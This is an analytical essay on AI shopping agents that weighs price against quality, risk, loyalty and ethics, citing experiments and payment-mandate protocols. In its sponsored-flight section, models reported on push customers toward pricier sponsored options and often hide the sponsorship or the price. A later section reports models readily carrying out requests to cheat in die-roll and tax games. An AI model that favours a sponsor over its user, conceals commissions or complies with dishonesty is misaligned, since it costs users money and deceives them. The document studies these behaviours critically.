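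If the agent asks only about the 40 orders that depart from habit, and these include eight of the ten mistakes, the approvals cost about $13 and save about $30. Even this assumes that the principal reads every request, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows. Someone who has approved fifty identical coffee orders will probably approve the fifty-first without noticing that the seller has changed.

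Asking for confirmation has value beyond preventing mistakes, because some people enjoy choosing. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) describes a study in which people booking trips learned that their choices were predictable, then deliberately picked options that didn't match their stated preferences. An agent that is always right might still annoy them. Bartholomew also mentions an agent that took 45 seconds to add eggs to a cart. Few people would want to wait that long and then check the result.

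### What a payment mandate records

When an agent pays without the principal watching, the seller and the bank need proof that it had permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the main attempt to provide this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes its original design. The principal's instruction becomes an Intent Mandate, a digital record whose cryptographic signature reveals any later tampering. When the agent finds something suitable, the principal signs a second record, the Cart Mandate, to approve that specific purchase. For tasks the principal has authorised in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

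The current version has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, which show that the user authorised the purchase. The first is for the seller and the second is for the companies that handle the money. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the Checkout Mandate also has an "open" form for purchases made while the user is away. It records the user's goals and constraints before there is a final cart, and a chain of signatures links the purchase back to it. Mandates have a narrow scope and an expiry date, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), so permission to buy coffee this week doesn't extend indefinitely.

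This works well for conditions that a purchase either meets or fails, such as a maximum price, a shoe size or a list of approved sellers. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) gives "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10" as an example of a signed goal. The agent then collects offers from sellers and ranks them itself. The signature covers the shoe and the size but not the ranking, where unstated preferences matter.

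A trade-off is harder to record usefully. The principal could write "I'd pay $4 more for a better rating" into a free-text goal, but checking whether the agent obeyed would require knowing every other coffee on sale at the time. A preference the principal has never stated can't appear in the record at all. Option A would fully comply with a mandate reading "1 kg of coffee, no more than $25". If the principal complained, the record would mostly count against them, because it would prove that they had authorised a purchase like this one.

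The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a rival standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, sets out the steps for creating, changing and completing a checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) argues that both protocols strengthen the record of what happened and who authorised it, but do not specify what a person needs to know to approve a purchase. For the coffee, one extra line would be enough: "This is not your usual roaster, whose coffee is $19."

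### When a sponsor sets the default

So far, the agent has chosen its defaults to suit the principal, but a developer, shop or advertiser may set them instead. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Princeton and the University of Washington tested what happens when the company running an AI assistant earns a commission on some of the options.

The researchers had 23 models recommend flights for a booking site. The site's instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour certain airlines, which were chosen at random in each trial. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one from another airline at little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

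Averaged over those conditions, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Models recommended it to 64.1% of customers whose job and circumstances suggested they were well-off, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. Only eight models recommended it to the poorer customers more than half the time. The gap seems to reflect an assumption that richer people mind the price less, which may be true but gives them no reason to pay almost double for the same journey.

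To separate the influences on a model, Wu and colleagues fitted a logit model to further trials that varied the customer's wealth and the commission:

Pr(sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare)

Here β measures how much weight the model gives to the customer's cost, γ how much it gives to the site's income, and α its bias towards the sponsored flight before it considers either. In most models, α was moderate to high and β mattered more consistently than γ. The models had mostly adopted the site's suggestion as a default and relaxed it for people who could least afford the fare, rather than carefully maximising the site's profit.

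When customers asked to book a flight on a specific airline, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The models stated no false facts about either flight, but when they mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and hid the price 21% of the time.

Telling the assistant to act only for the customer helped with most models but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under that instruction and almost every other like it, often more than 90% of the time. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones may behave better or worse. The flights in the test also differed almost only in price, whereas a real sponsored flight might have a better schedule that some customers would pay for.

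*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with ten open models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI, then tried adding a short sentence to the customer's request.

| What the customer adds | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
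| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers give much of the credit to the table, but the last two requests also state a preference for the lowest price. They work at least partly because the sponsor was exploiting the absence of that preference. Asking for the lowest price is good advice when choosing between two near-identical flights, but for coffee it would get the principal Option A.

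### Disclosure and loyalty

Most people won't know to add such a sentence, so the proposed reforms mainly concern companies. Wu and colleagues call for transparency when a model serves more than one party, and for oversight based on existing consumer protection law. They would hold the website responsible as well as the model's developer, since the website writes the instructions, and these can steer most models towards the customer. Each company would have to show that its chatbot puts users first.

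Bartholomew reported in May 2026 that the EU had delayed a disclosure framework for automated decisions, and that Congress was considering bills to make companies reveal how they trained their models. Disclosing the training would not have revealed the sponsorship in the flight experiment, because the sponsorship was in the instructions the site gave the model after training.

Disclosure also helps only if the customer reads it before the purchase. A customer who sees "this airline pays us a commission" beside a recommendation can give the recommendation less weight. When an agent buys on its own, the customer gets that notice with the receipt, and the ticket may not be refundable. The agent would have to disclose the commission before paying, or the customer would have to decide in advance whether commissions may influence the agent's choice.

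A duty of loyalty like the one that binds human agents goes further because it restricts what the agent may choose. It can still allow some sponsored purchases, since the sponsored flight is sometimes the best one. A regulator could run the same request with and without the sponsorship instruction and see whether the recommendation changes.

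## Weighing quality and risk against price

An agent with no sponsor still has to decide when a better product is worth its higher price. The price is listed, but a buyer usually learns about quality only after paying. A kettle's listing doesn't show how long the heating element will last, and for credence attributes, such as whether a vitamin does anything, even years of use may not reveal the answer. So the agent has to rely on signals of quality, and many current models respond most strongly to the star rating.

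### How far to trust the stars

De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average user ratings with test scores from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products independently, for 1,272 products in 120 categories. Given two products, the one with the higher user rating also had the better test score only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder (2016), where all three researchers worked. Tossing a coin would give 50%. If ratings and test scores both follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in the right order depends on their correlation, r:

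share in the right order = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A share of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews and ratings* reports that even when two products were more than a full star apart, the higher-rated one was better only about 65% of the time. In the ACES simulator, GPT-4.1 would accept a 67% higher price for an extra tenth of a star, which is hard to justify on this evidence.

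The ratings also failed to predict second-hand prices, and they were higher for expensive products and premium brands than the test scores warranted. If an agent pays extra for a higher rating, part of that rating may therefore reflect the product's high price. Shoppers tend to assume the opposite, that ratings reflect quality minus price, according to an early abstract of *Navigating by the Stars*.

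A German replication, Köcher and Köcher's *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (2018), found much the same using tests by the consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest. The test winner also had the best average Amazon rating in only 69 of 224 categories, according to TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?*. Categories averaged about six products, so picking at random would have found the winner roughly one time in six, while picking the top-rated product found it nearly one time in three. The link between ratings and test results weakened the longer a product had been on the market, and disappeared for older products.

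One likely reason is that many averages rest on few reviews; the link with test scores was stronger where there were more. At one large retailer, only 1.5% of buyers left a review, according to The Conversation. Another likely reason is that people judge a product against their expectations, so a worse product can earn a higher rating than a better one, as *On the Comparability of User-Generated Star Ratings* argues. A $20 speaker that is better than its owner expected may get a higher rating than a $200 speaker that works as expected. This effect works against premium brands' advantage, so an agent can't correct for bias simply by lowering the ratings of expensive products.

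The study drew published objections. Simonson (2016), in *Imperfect Progress*, replied that reviews often greatly help people estimate quality and that the study's conclusions were overstated. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising, since reviewers differ in their tastes and circumstances. They added that uncorrelated sources can improve a decision. De Langhe and colleagues replied in *Star wars*, where they defended the importance of objective performance and said that Winer and Fader had misunderstood their goals.

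Winer and Fader are right about the arithmetic. If one signal has a correlation of 0.22 with quality and an unrelated signal has 0.30, the best combination of the two reaches 0.37. But a signal can also be unrelated to the others because it is mostly noise, so a low correlation with them is not in itself a reason to use it. The better defence of ratings is that a laboratory score isn't what the principal wants either. An agent buying coffee should trust people who drank it, but an agent buying a smoke alarm should trust the laboratory.

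### Prices, warranties and returns

A high price is some evidence of quality. The Fiscal Times reported that price predicted test scores better than star ratings did in the Consumer Reports data. The strength of this evidence depends on the market. *Fooled by Heteroscedastic Randomness*, by De Langhe, van Osselaer and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.60 between price and expert scores for Italian sparkling wines, so ranking by price would put about 70% of pairs in the right order. Expensive bottles were reliably good, while cheap ones varied widely. The paper's contrasting case is laundry detergent, where cheap products are reliably poor and expensive ones are unpredictable. An agent can therefore look for good cheap wines if it has a trustworthy review, but it learns little from a detergent's high price.

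Even when a higher price reliably indicates higher quality, the improvement may not be worth the extra money. If paying $5 more brings an average improvement that the principal values at $3, the agent should buy the cheaper product.

Warranties are informative because they cost more to the makers of bad products. Suppose a printer costs $100 to replace. A maker that expects 5% of its printers to fail within three years will spend $5 per printer on a three-year warranty, while one that expects 30% to fail will spend $30. The second maker has good reason not to offer it. The signal weakens if owners don't file claims. If only one in five does, the difference in cost between the two makers shrinks from $25 to $5 per printer. An agent that keeps the receipt and files the claim would make the warranty worth more to its principal.

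Return rates are harder to fake than positive reviews, since sending something back takes effort. But people return clothes because they don't fit, not just because they fall apart, and a kettle that fails in its third year never shows up in the figures. The agent should compare return rates only between similar products, and shouldn't treat them as evidence of durability.

### Cost per year of use

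An agent can weigh durability against price by dividing a product's price by the years it lasts. The figures below are invented, and the last row adds $10 for the half hour the principal spends on each purchase.

| | Cheap kettle | Sturdy kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $25 | $60 |
| Average life | 2 years | 6 years |
| Cost per year | $12.50 | $10.00 |
| Cost per year, including the principal's time | $17.50 | $11.67 |

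Not counting the principal's time, the sturdy kettle is cheaper in the long run if it lasts more than 4.8 years. When lifetimes vary, the agent should divide the price by the average life to get the yearly cost. If half the sturdy kettles fail after two years and half after ten, the average life is still six years, and someone who keeps replacing them pays $10 a year. Averaging the two yearly costs, $30 and $6, would wrongly give $18.

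The calculation also depends on the principal's plans and budget. Someone who is moving abroad next year needs a kettle for only one year, so they should buy the $25 one unless they can resell the sturdy one. Someone with $40 until payday can't buy the sturdy kettle, however little it costs per year. Shops rarely list how long a kettle will last, so the six years is an estimate.

### What the purchase is for

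The same person can reasonably want different quality on different days. The principal in the original coffee example will pay extra for a better rating and the familiar roaster because they drink the coffee black every morning. If they need a kilogram for a batch of tiramisu, both extras may be worth nothing. The agent should then buy Option A, despite the six earlier orders.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested how purpose affects the choices of 12 models. They started from an economic theory in which a shopper values an option as

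value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

According to the theory, people first classify a purchase as practical or as a pleasure by comparing it with similar purchases they remember. Seeing it as a pleasure makes them care more about quality and less about price. For example, jam is a practical purchase in a convenience store but may be a pleasure in a farm shop.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write descriptions and prices for 100 unbranded products at five levels of quality. Each model chose between a standard version and the version one level above it. In the neutral condition, the shopper said only that they needed the product. In the other conditions, a sentence suggested either pleasure or practicality, for example by calling the purchase a treat or an ordinary replacement. The researchers then varied the price and quality of the better version to measure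 how strongly the models responded to each.

| What the theory predicts | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Pleasure cues lead to more premium purchases | All 12 did this, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose premium as with practical cues |
| Pleasure cues reduce sensitivity to price and raise sensitivity to quality | Both shifts appeared in 26% of combinations of model and cue, only one in 62%, and neither in 12% |
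| Cues matter most for products that could be either | This held on average across the seven open models tested |

The models thus moved in the same direction as people, but mostly without the change in weights that is supposed to explain the shift. This could matter when the premium version is hardly better. A person buying a treat should notice that the extra money buys little extra quality, but a model may upgrade anyway because the word "treat" made premium products more attractive in general.

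With no cue, the rate at which the models chose premium was 2.8 times closer to their rate for pleasure purchases than to their rate for practical ones. A principal who writes "I need a chef's knife" therefore gets something close to what the model would buy for a person treating themselves. Some of the cues revealed little about purpose. The models chose premium more often when given a description of a curated shop page than when given one of a comparison page sorted by price, so the retailer's layout could influence how much the agent spends.

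Earlier purchases in the same conversation also affected the models' choices. When the researchers put eight example purchases before a neutral question, models chose the premium option 49% of the time if all the examples were practical and 74% of the time if all were pleasurable. An agent that has spent the morning buying birthday presents might therefore overspend on dish soap in the afternoon. Neither using a larger model nor having it reason before answering reliably reduced this sensitivity to context.

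Sun and colleagues took their predictions from theory and earlier studies of people, and did not ask people the same questions. They also had GPT 5.4 score each product's quality from its description. The comparison with humans is therefore less direct than the comparison between cues, for which they showed the same model the same two products.

### Expected loss and the price of certainty

Risk also affects what a product is worth. With Option A, the coffee buyer who cares about none of the extras gains $16 if the parcel arrives and loses $4 if it doesn't. Non-delivery leaves the buyer $20 worse off, and a 10% chance of it lowers the average gain by $2, from $16 to $14.

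A certainty equivalent is the sure gain that someone finds exactly as good as a gamble. For a risk-neutral buyer, it equals the average, so Option A is as good as a certain $14.00. A risk-averse buyer would accept less to avoid the uncertainty. One common model is

certainty equivalent = −R × ln(average of e^(−gain ÷ R))

where R is the person's risk tolerance in dollars. Roughly speaking, they would just turn down a coin toss that wins them R or loses them half of R.

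| Buyer's attitude to risk | Option A | Option B | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $14.00 | $10.80 | A |
| Would just refuse to win $10 or lose $5 | $11.06 | $10.38 | A |
| Would just refuse to win $5 or lose $2.50 | $6.75 | $8.85 | B |

Only the most cautious of these buyers should pay $5 more for the safer delivery. The original principal should buy B however risk-averse they are, since it was already the best option and risk aversion widens its lead. But if the roaster's website blocks the agent, A leads C by only 20 cents, so anyone who would refuse a coin toss to win $80 or lose $40 is better off with C.

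Caution about small sums becomes expensive when an agent applies it to every order. The buyer in the second row would pay $4.94 to remove a 10% chance of losing $20. Over 200 such orders a year, that comes to $988. Without the protection, their losses would average $400 and rarely exceed about $570, provided the failures are independent. An agent that handles all the orders can see this total, which a person deciding one order at a time may miss.

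### Risks that a refund doesn't cover

That argument works for money because gains on some orders make up for losses on others. But savings on earlier purchases don't compensate for an injury from a faulty car seat, and the person at risk may not be the one who gave the instruction.

A deadline can increase the loss from a failed delivery. If the coffee is for a wedding breakfast on Saturday, a missing parcel may cost $100 instead of $20. For a buyer who cares about none of the extras, A is then worth $6 on average and B $10, so such a buyer would prefer B even if risk-neutral. B becomes the better choice for this buyer once a failed delivery costs more than about $56. An agent that knows about the wedding can therefore choose B without knowing its principal's attitude to risk.

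### How well people choose for someone else

People are often, but not always, more cautious when they choose for others than when they choose for themselves. The best evidence on how accurately they choose for others comes from medicine, where relatives may have to decide for a patient who can't speak. Under the usual standard, relatives are supposed to predict what the patient would have chosen.

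*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that gave hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. For dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%.

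Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke scenarios, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always answered yes would have been right slightly more often.

The evidence on whether conversation helps surrogates is mixed. One small study in the dementia review linked earlier discussions to higher accuracy, and in another, surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew* notes that discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors occur because surrogates' risk preferences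 differ from their partners', not only because they misjudge their partners' wishes.

Decisions about life support are very different from shopping, and people may be better at predicting which coffee their spouse wants. But if close relatives can confuse their own attitude to risk with the patient's, developers shouldn't assume that an agent will avoid the same mistake just because it has served someone for a long time.

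### The models' own attitudes to risk

Language models also have their own attitudes to risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All 12 were risk-averse, but the strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold. The researchers also trained a small Llama model towards two chosen attitudes, and its later choices matched both closely. So a developer can change a model's default attitude to risk, at least for simple investment choices.

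In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine newer models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sure amount, and varied who would receive the tokens. The table gives certainty equivalents for six of the models. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
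|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, and the other four showed no clear difference. If a token were worth a dollar, Kimi K3 would be as cautious as someone who would narrowly refuse a bet to win $22 or lose $11. Even Kimi K3 would buy Option A for the person who wants plain coffee.

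The newer models in this study were mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones, which seems to conflict with Buchanan and Foster's result. Differences between the tests could explain this. Buchanan and Foster used mostly older models and made them answer immediately, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models were more cautious when they couldn't reason first. Investment was also the only realistic scenario in which several otherwise neutral models became strongly cautious.

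The four frontier models tested on larger sums became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share rose from 10% to 24%. A principal who tries out an agent on groceries may therefore find it more cautious when it books a holiday.

Near-neutrality has a drawback for shopping, because newer models often calculated the average and ignored the scenario. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. An agent that treats the wedding coffee as an ordinary bet will underestimate the loss. Responses were steadier when the prompt spelled out a consequence, such as a bridge closing, so it may help to tell the agent what happens if the parcel is late. However, all the bets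 had even odds, and nobody has shown that responses to them predict how a model handles a 10% chance of a missing parcel.

### What an agent may assume without asking

An agent may assume that the principal wants something that works for its evident purpose and lasts as long as they will need it. If two products are otherwise alike and both fit the budget, it may choose the one that costs less per year of use. It shouldn't assume that the principal wants the premium version because the purchase sounds enjoyable or the shop looks expensive, or pay much more for a slightly higher star rating. When the better version costs a lot more and the purpose is unclear, the agent should ask what the product is for.

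An agent may weigh small, independent risks of losing money by their expected loss, unless the principal has said they prefer to play safe. It may also assume that the principal doesn't want to save money by accepting an unusual danger to anyone's health or safety, or by missing a date they have given. It must not guess their attitude to a loss that would be large for them and that they couldn't recover. If a non-refundable flight would save $60 on a $400 ticket, the agent should ask how firm the principal's plans are before booking, because the principal could lose the fare if those plans change.

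## Weighing loyalty and ethical concerns against price

People also pay more for reasons unrelated to how well a product works or whether it arrives. They may keep going to a shop they have used for years, or want the people who made a product to have earned a decent wage. An agent can't get a laboratory score for either of these, and past orders are a poor guide to both.

### Four reasons for going back to the same shop

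Several things can look like loyalty in a purchase history. As with the six coffee orders, the principal may like what the shop sells or may be buying out of habit. They may also stay because leaving takes money or effort, such as giving up reward points or setting up a new account, which economists call a switching cost. Or they may value the relationship itself, perhaps because the owner once let them pay late. That commitment would keep them there even if another shop sold identical goods for less.

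With enough data, economists can separate taste from the rest. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, studied households' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. In a slightly simplified version of their model, a household's utility from a brand is

utility = δ − α × price + γ × (1 if this was the last brand it bought, 0 if not) + ε

Here δ is the household's lasting taste for the brand, α is its sensitivity to price, γ is the effect of its last purchase, and ε is the part that looks random.

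Temporary sales help to reveal γ. A household that usually buys Brand A may try Brand B during a sale. If only taste matters, the household will be no more likely to buy B after the sale than before. If it keeps buying B for a while at full price, the purchase itself has changed its later choices, an effect economists call state dependence.

The comparison has to allow for differences in taste. If half of all households always prefer A and half always prefer B, each household's last purchase predicts its next one perfectly, even though no household is buying out of habit. Dubé and colleagues therefore let tastes vary flexibly between households, and still estimated that the effect of the last purchase was equivalent to 15% to 60% of the product's price.

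Estimates of loyalty from purchase records can be badly off. The records usually begin after a household has already been shopping for some time, so the analyst has to assume something about what it bought before. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues) found that popular shortcuts for handling this can bias the estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.5. An agent newly connected to someone's account has the same problem, and it has only one household to learn from.

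The tendency to rebuy the same brand could also have several causes. People may not bother to look at alternatives (search), or may prefer a brand whose quality they already know (learning). Or buying and using a brand may make them like it more, which is what Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) call loyalty. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, they found that their data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. An agent that can compare a hundred brands with very little effort would overcome inertia that came from the effort of searching, but a buyer who has come to like the familiar margarine will still like it. The finding concerns everyday packaged goods, though, and search probably matters more for kettles or insurance.

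In the formula, a bonus of γ for the familiar brand leads to the same choices as a penalty of γ on every other brand, as long as the household always buys something. Purchase records therefore can't show whether people enjoy staying with a brand or dislike the trouble of switching. Commitment to the brand could also produce the same purchases.

### A local shop that charges 10% more

Suppose the principal's weekly groceries cost $55 at the local shop they have always used and $50 at a supermarket. Staying with the shop costs them an extra $5 a week, or $260 a year.

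| Why the principal stays | What the extra $5 buys | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Better bread and cheese | Keep buying those there, and consider moving the rest |
| Habit | Not having to get used to something new | Suggest trying the supermarket |
| Switching cost | Avoiding a one-off chore | Offer to do the chore, then move the order |
| Commitment | Custom for a shop they want to support | Stay, and agree how much extra is acceptable |

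If the reason is taste, the agent may be able to split the order. Say the bread and cheese make up $15 of the supermarket's $50 total. Buying them locally adds $1.50, and buying everything else at the supermarket saves $3.50, so the split is worthwhile if that saving outweighs the fees and trouble of a second delivery.

When habit keeps the principal at a shop, whether to switch depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the estimates for juice and margarine carried over to shops, switching would feel like a loss of $8.25 to $33. Someone deciding one week at a time would stay, because even the lower figure is more than the $5 weekly saving. But in the model the loss happens only once, because the habit shifts to the new shop with the first purchase there, so the saving would cover it in two to seven weeks. Real habits probably take longer to shift, and the principal has to live with the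 change, so the agent should propose it rather than impose it.

An agent helps most by reducing switching costs. If the principal's time is worth $20 an hour, spending twenty minutes opening an account and rebuilding a shopping list costs them $6.67. When the agent does this work, the principal only has to spend a minute approving it. The agent can't prevent the loss of unspent reward points, so it should count their value as part of the cost of switching.

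For a committed customer, the $5 isn't a waste, and an agent that reports a cheaper supermarket every week is annoying. The agent may still damage the relationship it is trying to preserve if the principal also values talking to the shopkeeper, because ordering online keeps the money coming in but ends the visits.

The agent can distinguish commitment from the other three by asking, "If another shop sold exactly the same things for $5 less, and I handled the change, would you want to move?" Because the goods are identical, taste shouldn't affect the answer, and the offer of help removes most of the effort of switching. A "no" could still come from habit or a wish to sound loyal, so the agent should ask again if the price gap grows.

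Even a committed principal should set a limit, because sellers respond to loyalty. In the 2006 model, a firm with attached customers has a reason to raise their prices, but also a reason to cut prices to win customers who will stay. In one simulation, a buyer who stayed with the same firm 77% of the time paid less on average than a buyer with no attachment. When the attachment was much stronger, the incentive to raise prices outweighed the incentive to cut them, and prices rose. An agent that stays with the local shop whatever it charges is an extreme case of strong attachment. An agent that stays up to a 15% premium gives the shop steady business and some reason to restrain its prices.

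### What people say about ethics and what they pay for

Six orders from one roaster suggest loyalty, but purchase histories rarely offer similar evidence of ethical concerns, because most people have rarely made a purchase in which the ethical difference was clear. Surveys suggest that people would pay more for ethical products. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira) cites a 2006 survey in which over 75% of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for fair-trade coffee, a premium of about 16%. More than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. These answers may overstate what buyers would actually pay, since respondents didn't have to spend the money.

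Hainmueller and colleagues studied actual purchases of fair-trade coffee in 26 stores of a US grocery chain. The two best-selling fair-trade coffees, a French roast and a cheaper blend, were sold from self-service bins. For four weeks, half the stores put a fair-trade label on these bins, while the other half used a similar label with only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels. A second experiment kept the fair-trade labels in every store but raised both prices by $1 in half the stores at a time, with the message "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!"

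| | French roast | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales from the fair-trade label | +8% | +13% |
| Change in sales from the $1 increase | +2% | −30% |

The chain's earlier promotions suggest that an ordinary $1 increase would have cut sales of either coffee by about a third. Sales of the blend fell by almost that much, so linking the increase to fair trade made little difference to its buyers. Sales of the French roast hardly changed, although the estimate is consistent with anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise.

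The results contradict both the survey and the cynical view that nobody pays extra for ethical products. One group of customers behaved roughly in line with the survey, and another wanted the cheapest coffee. The researchers had only each store's sales totals, so they couldn't tell which shoppers belonged to which group. An agent that knows its principal always buys the cheapest coffee has only weak evidence that they won't pay extra for the label.

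The label's effect at unchanged prices was also modest in absolute terms. The two coffees made up about 17% of bulk coffee sales, so a 10% rise in their sales amounts to less than 2% of the total. Most people evidently didn't change coffees for a label, even a free one. These stores charged no more for certified coffee than for similar uncertified coffee, which Hainmueller and colleagues say is common among US retailers. Before an agent asks its principal to pay $3 for certification, it should therefore check whether a comparable certified coffee costs the same as the usual one.

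### Ethical information that buyers avoid

A buyer's history of cheap purchases may also reflect a choice not to learn about ethical problems. Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin reported in 2005 that shoppers often fail to ask for ethical information that they would use if they had it. Ehrich's dissertation, *Willful ignorance*, describes three studies that compared how often people requested such information with how much it affected their choices in a conjoint task. People who cared about an issue were especially likely to avoid information about it, apparently to escape negative emotions, especially anger.

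A later experiment offered 147 students four facts about several brands of jeans but let each student see only two. For half the students, one of the four was whether the company used child labour. More than 85% of those students chose not to see that fact, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked at random, according to Quartz's *Why are shoppers being asked to buy ethically or not*. *Good Intentions* (Reczek, Irwin and Zane, 2022), by three of the researchers behind this work, adds that the students who had skipped the fact judged a shopper who had looked at it to be boring, unfashionable and unsexy. In a similar study with backpacks, people who had disparaged an ethical shopper afterwards said they cared less about the environment.

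People also avoid unwelcome ethical facts by forgetting them after learning them. Reczek and colleagues had 236 students memorise whether each of six desk brands used wood from endangered rainforests or from sustainable farms. Fifteen minutes later, the students correctly remembered the source 60% of the time for the sustainable desks but 45% of the time for the rainforest desks. An ethical report that an agent sends at the end of the month will therefore probably have little effect on the next purchase.

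This leaves an agent with two poor sources of evidence, what the principal says and what they have bought. A principal who says that factory workers deserve better may be describing the shopper they would like to be. The ten pairs of cheap jeans the same principal bought without looking into how they were made don't show what they would have bought if the facts had been next to the price. Which source to use depends partly on whether the agent aims at what people would choose alone, if informed, or on reflection. Whatever the agent's aim, the best evidence is a choice the principal made knowing both the price and the ethical facts.

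Delegation could help, because the agent can check how a product was made so that the principal doesn't have to. A principal could say, "Pay up to 5% more to avoid child labour, and spare me the details." On a $70 pair of jeans, the agent could then spend up to $3.50 extra. If people avoid the facts because reading them is unpleasant, such a rule lets them act on their concern without reading them.

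The agent would then have to decide what missing information means. In theory, sellers with good working conditions will advertise them, so buyers should suspect sellers that don't. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were far too forgiving when sellers deliberately withheld information. An agent can be more suspicious, but it needs to know how certification works. Fair-trade certification is generally open only to small family farms that belong to cooperatives, so a large estate that pays its workers well may be unable to get it. A seller's refusal to answer a direct question about wages is stronger evidence of poor pay than the lack of a label.

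### Whether delegation weakens moral restraint

An agent that reads the labour report for its principal may help them act more ethically, but delegation can also let people benefit from something they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point reported, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

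| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The researchers suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly.

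The 15% is close to chance. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. For the sets of examples, chance would give 33%. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much people over-reported, so the way honesty was scored doesn't explain the whole effect.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter described their own instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for machines. The language models complied much more often than people did. Of the four models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second game, participants had to declare earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models followed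 about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two games, even though refusing cost them money.

Asking a shopping agent for the lowest price is a lot like turning the dial to profit. Hardly anyone would tell an agent to buy from a factory that employs children, but an agent that looks only at price may do so anyway, without the principal ever having to think about it. The models' compliance may also carry over to shopping, although all four models are now old.

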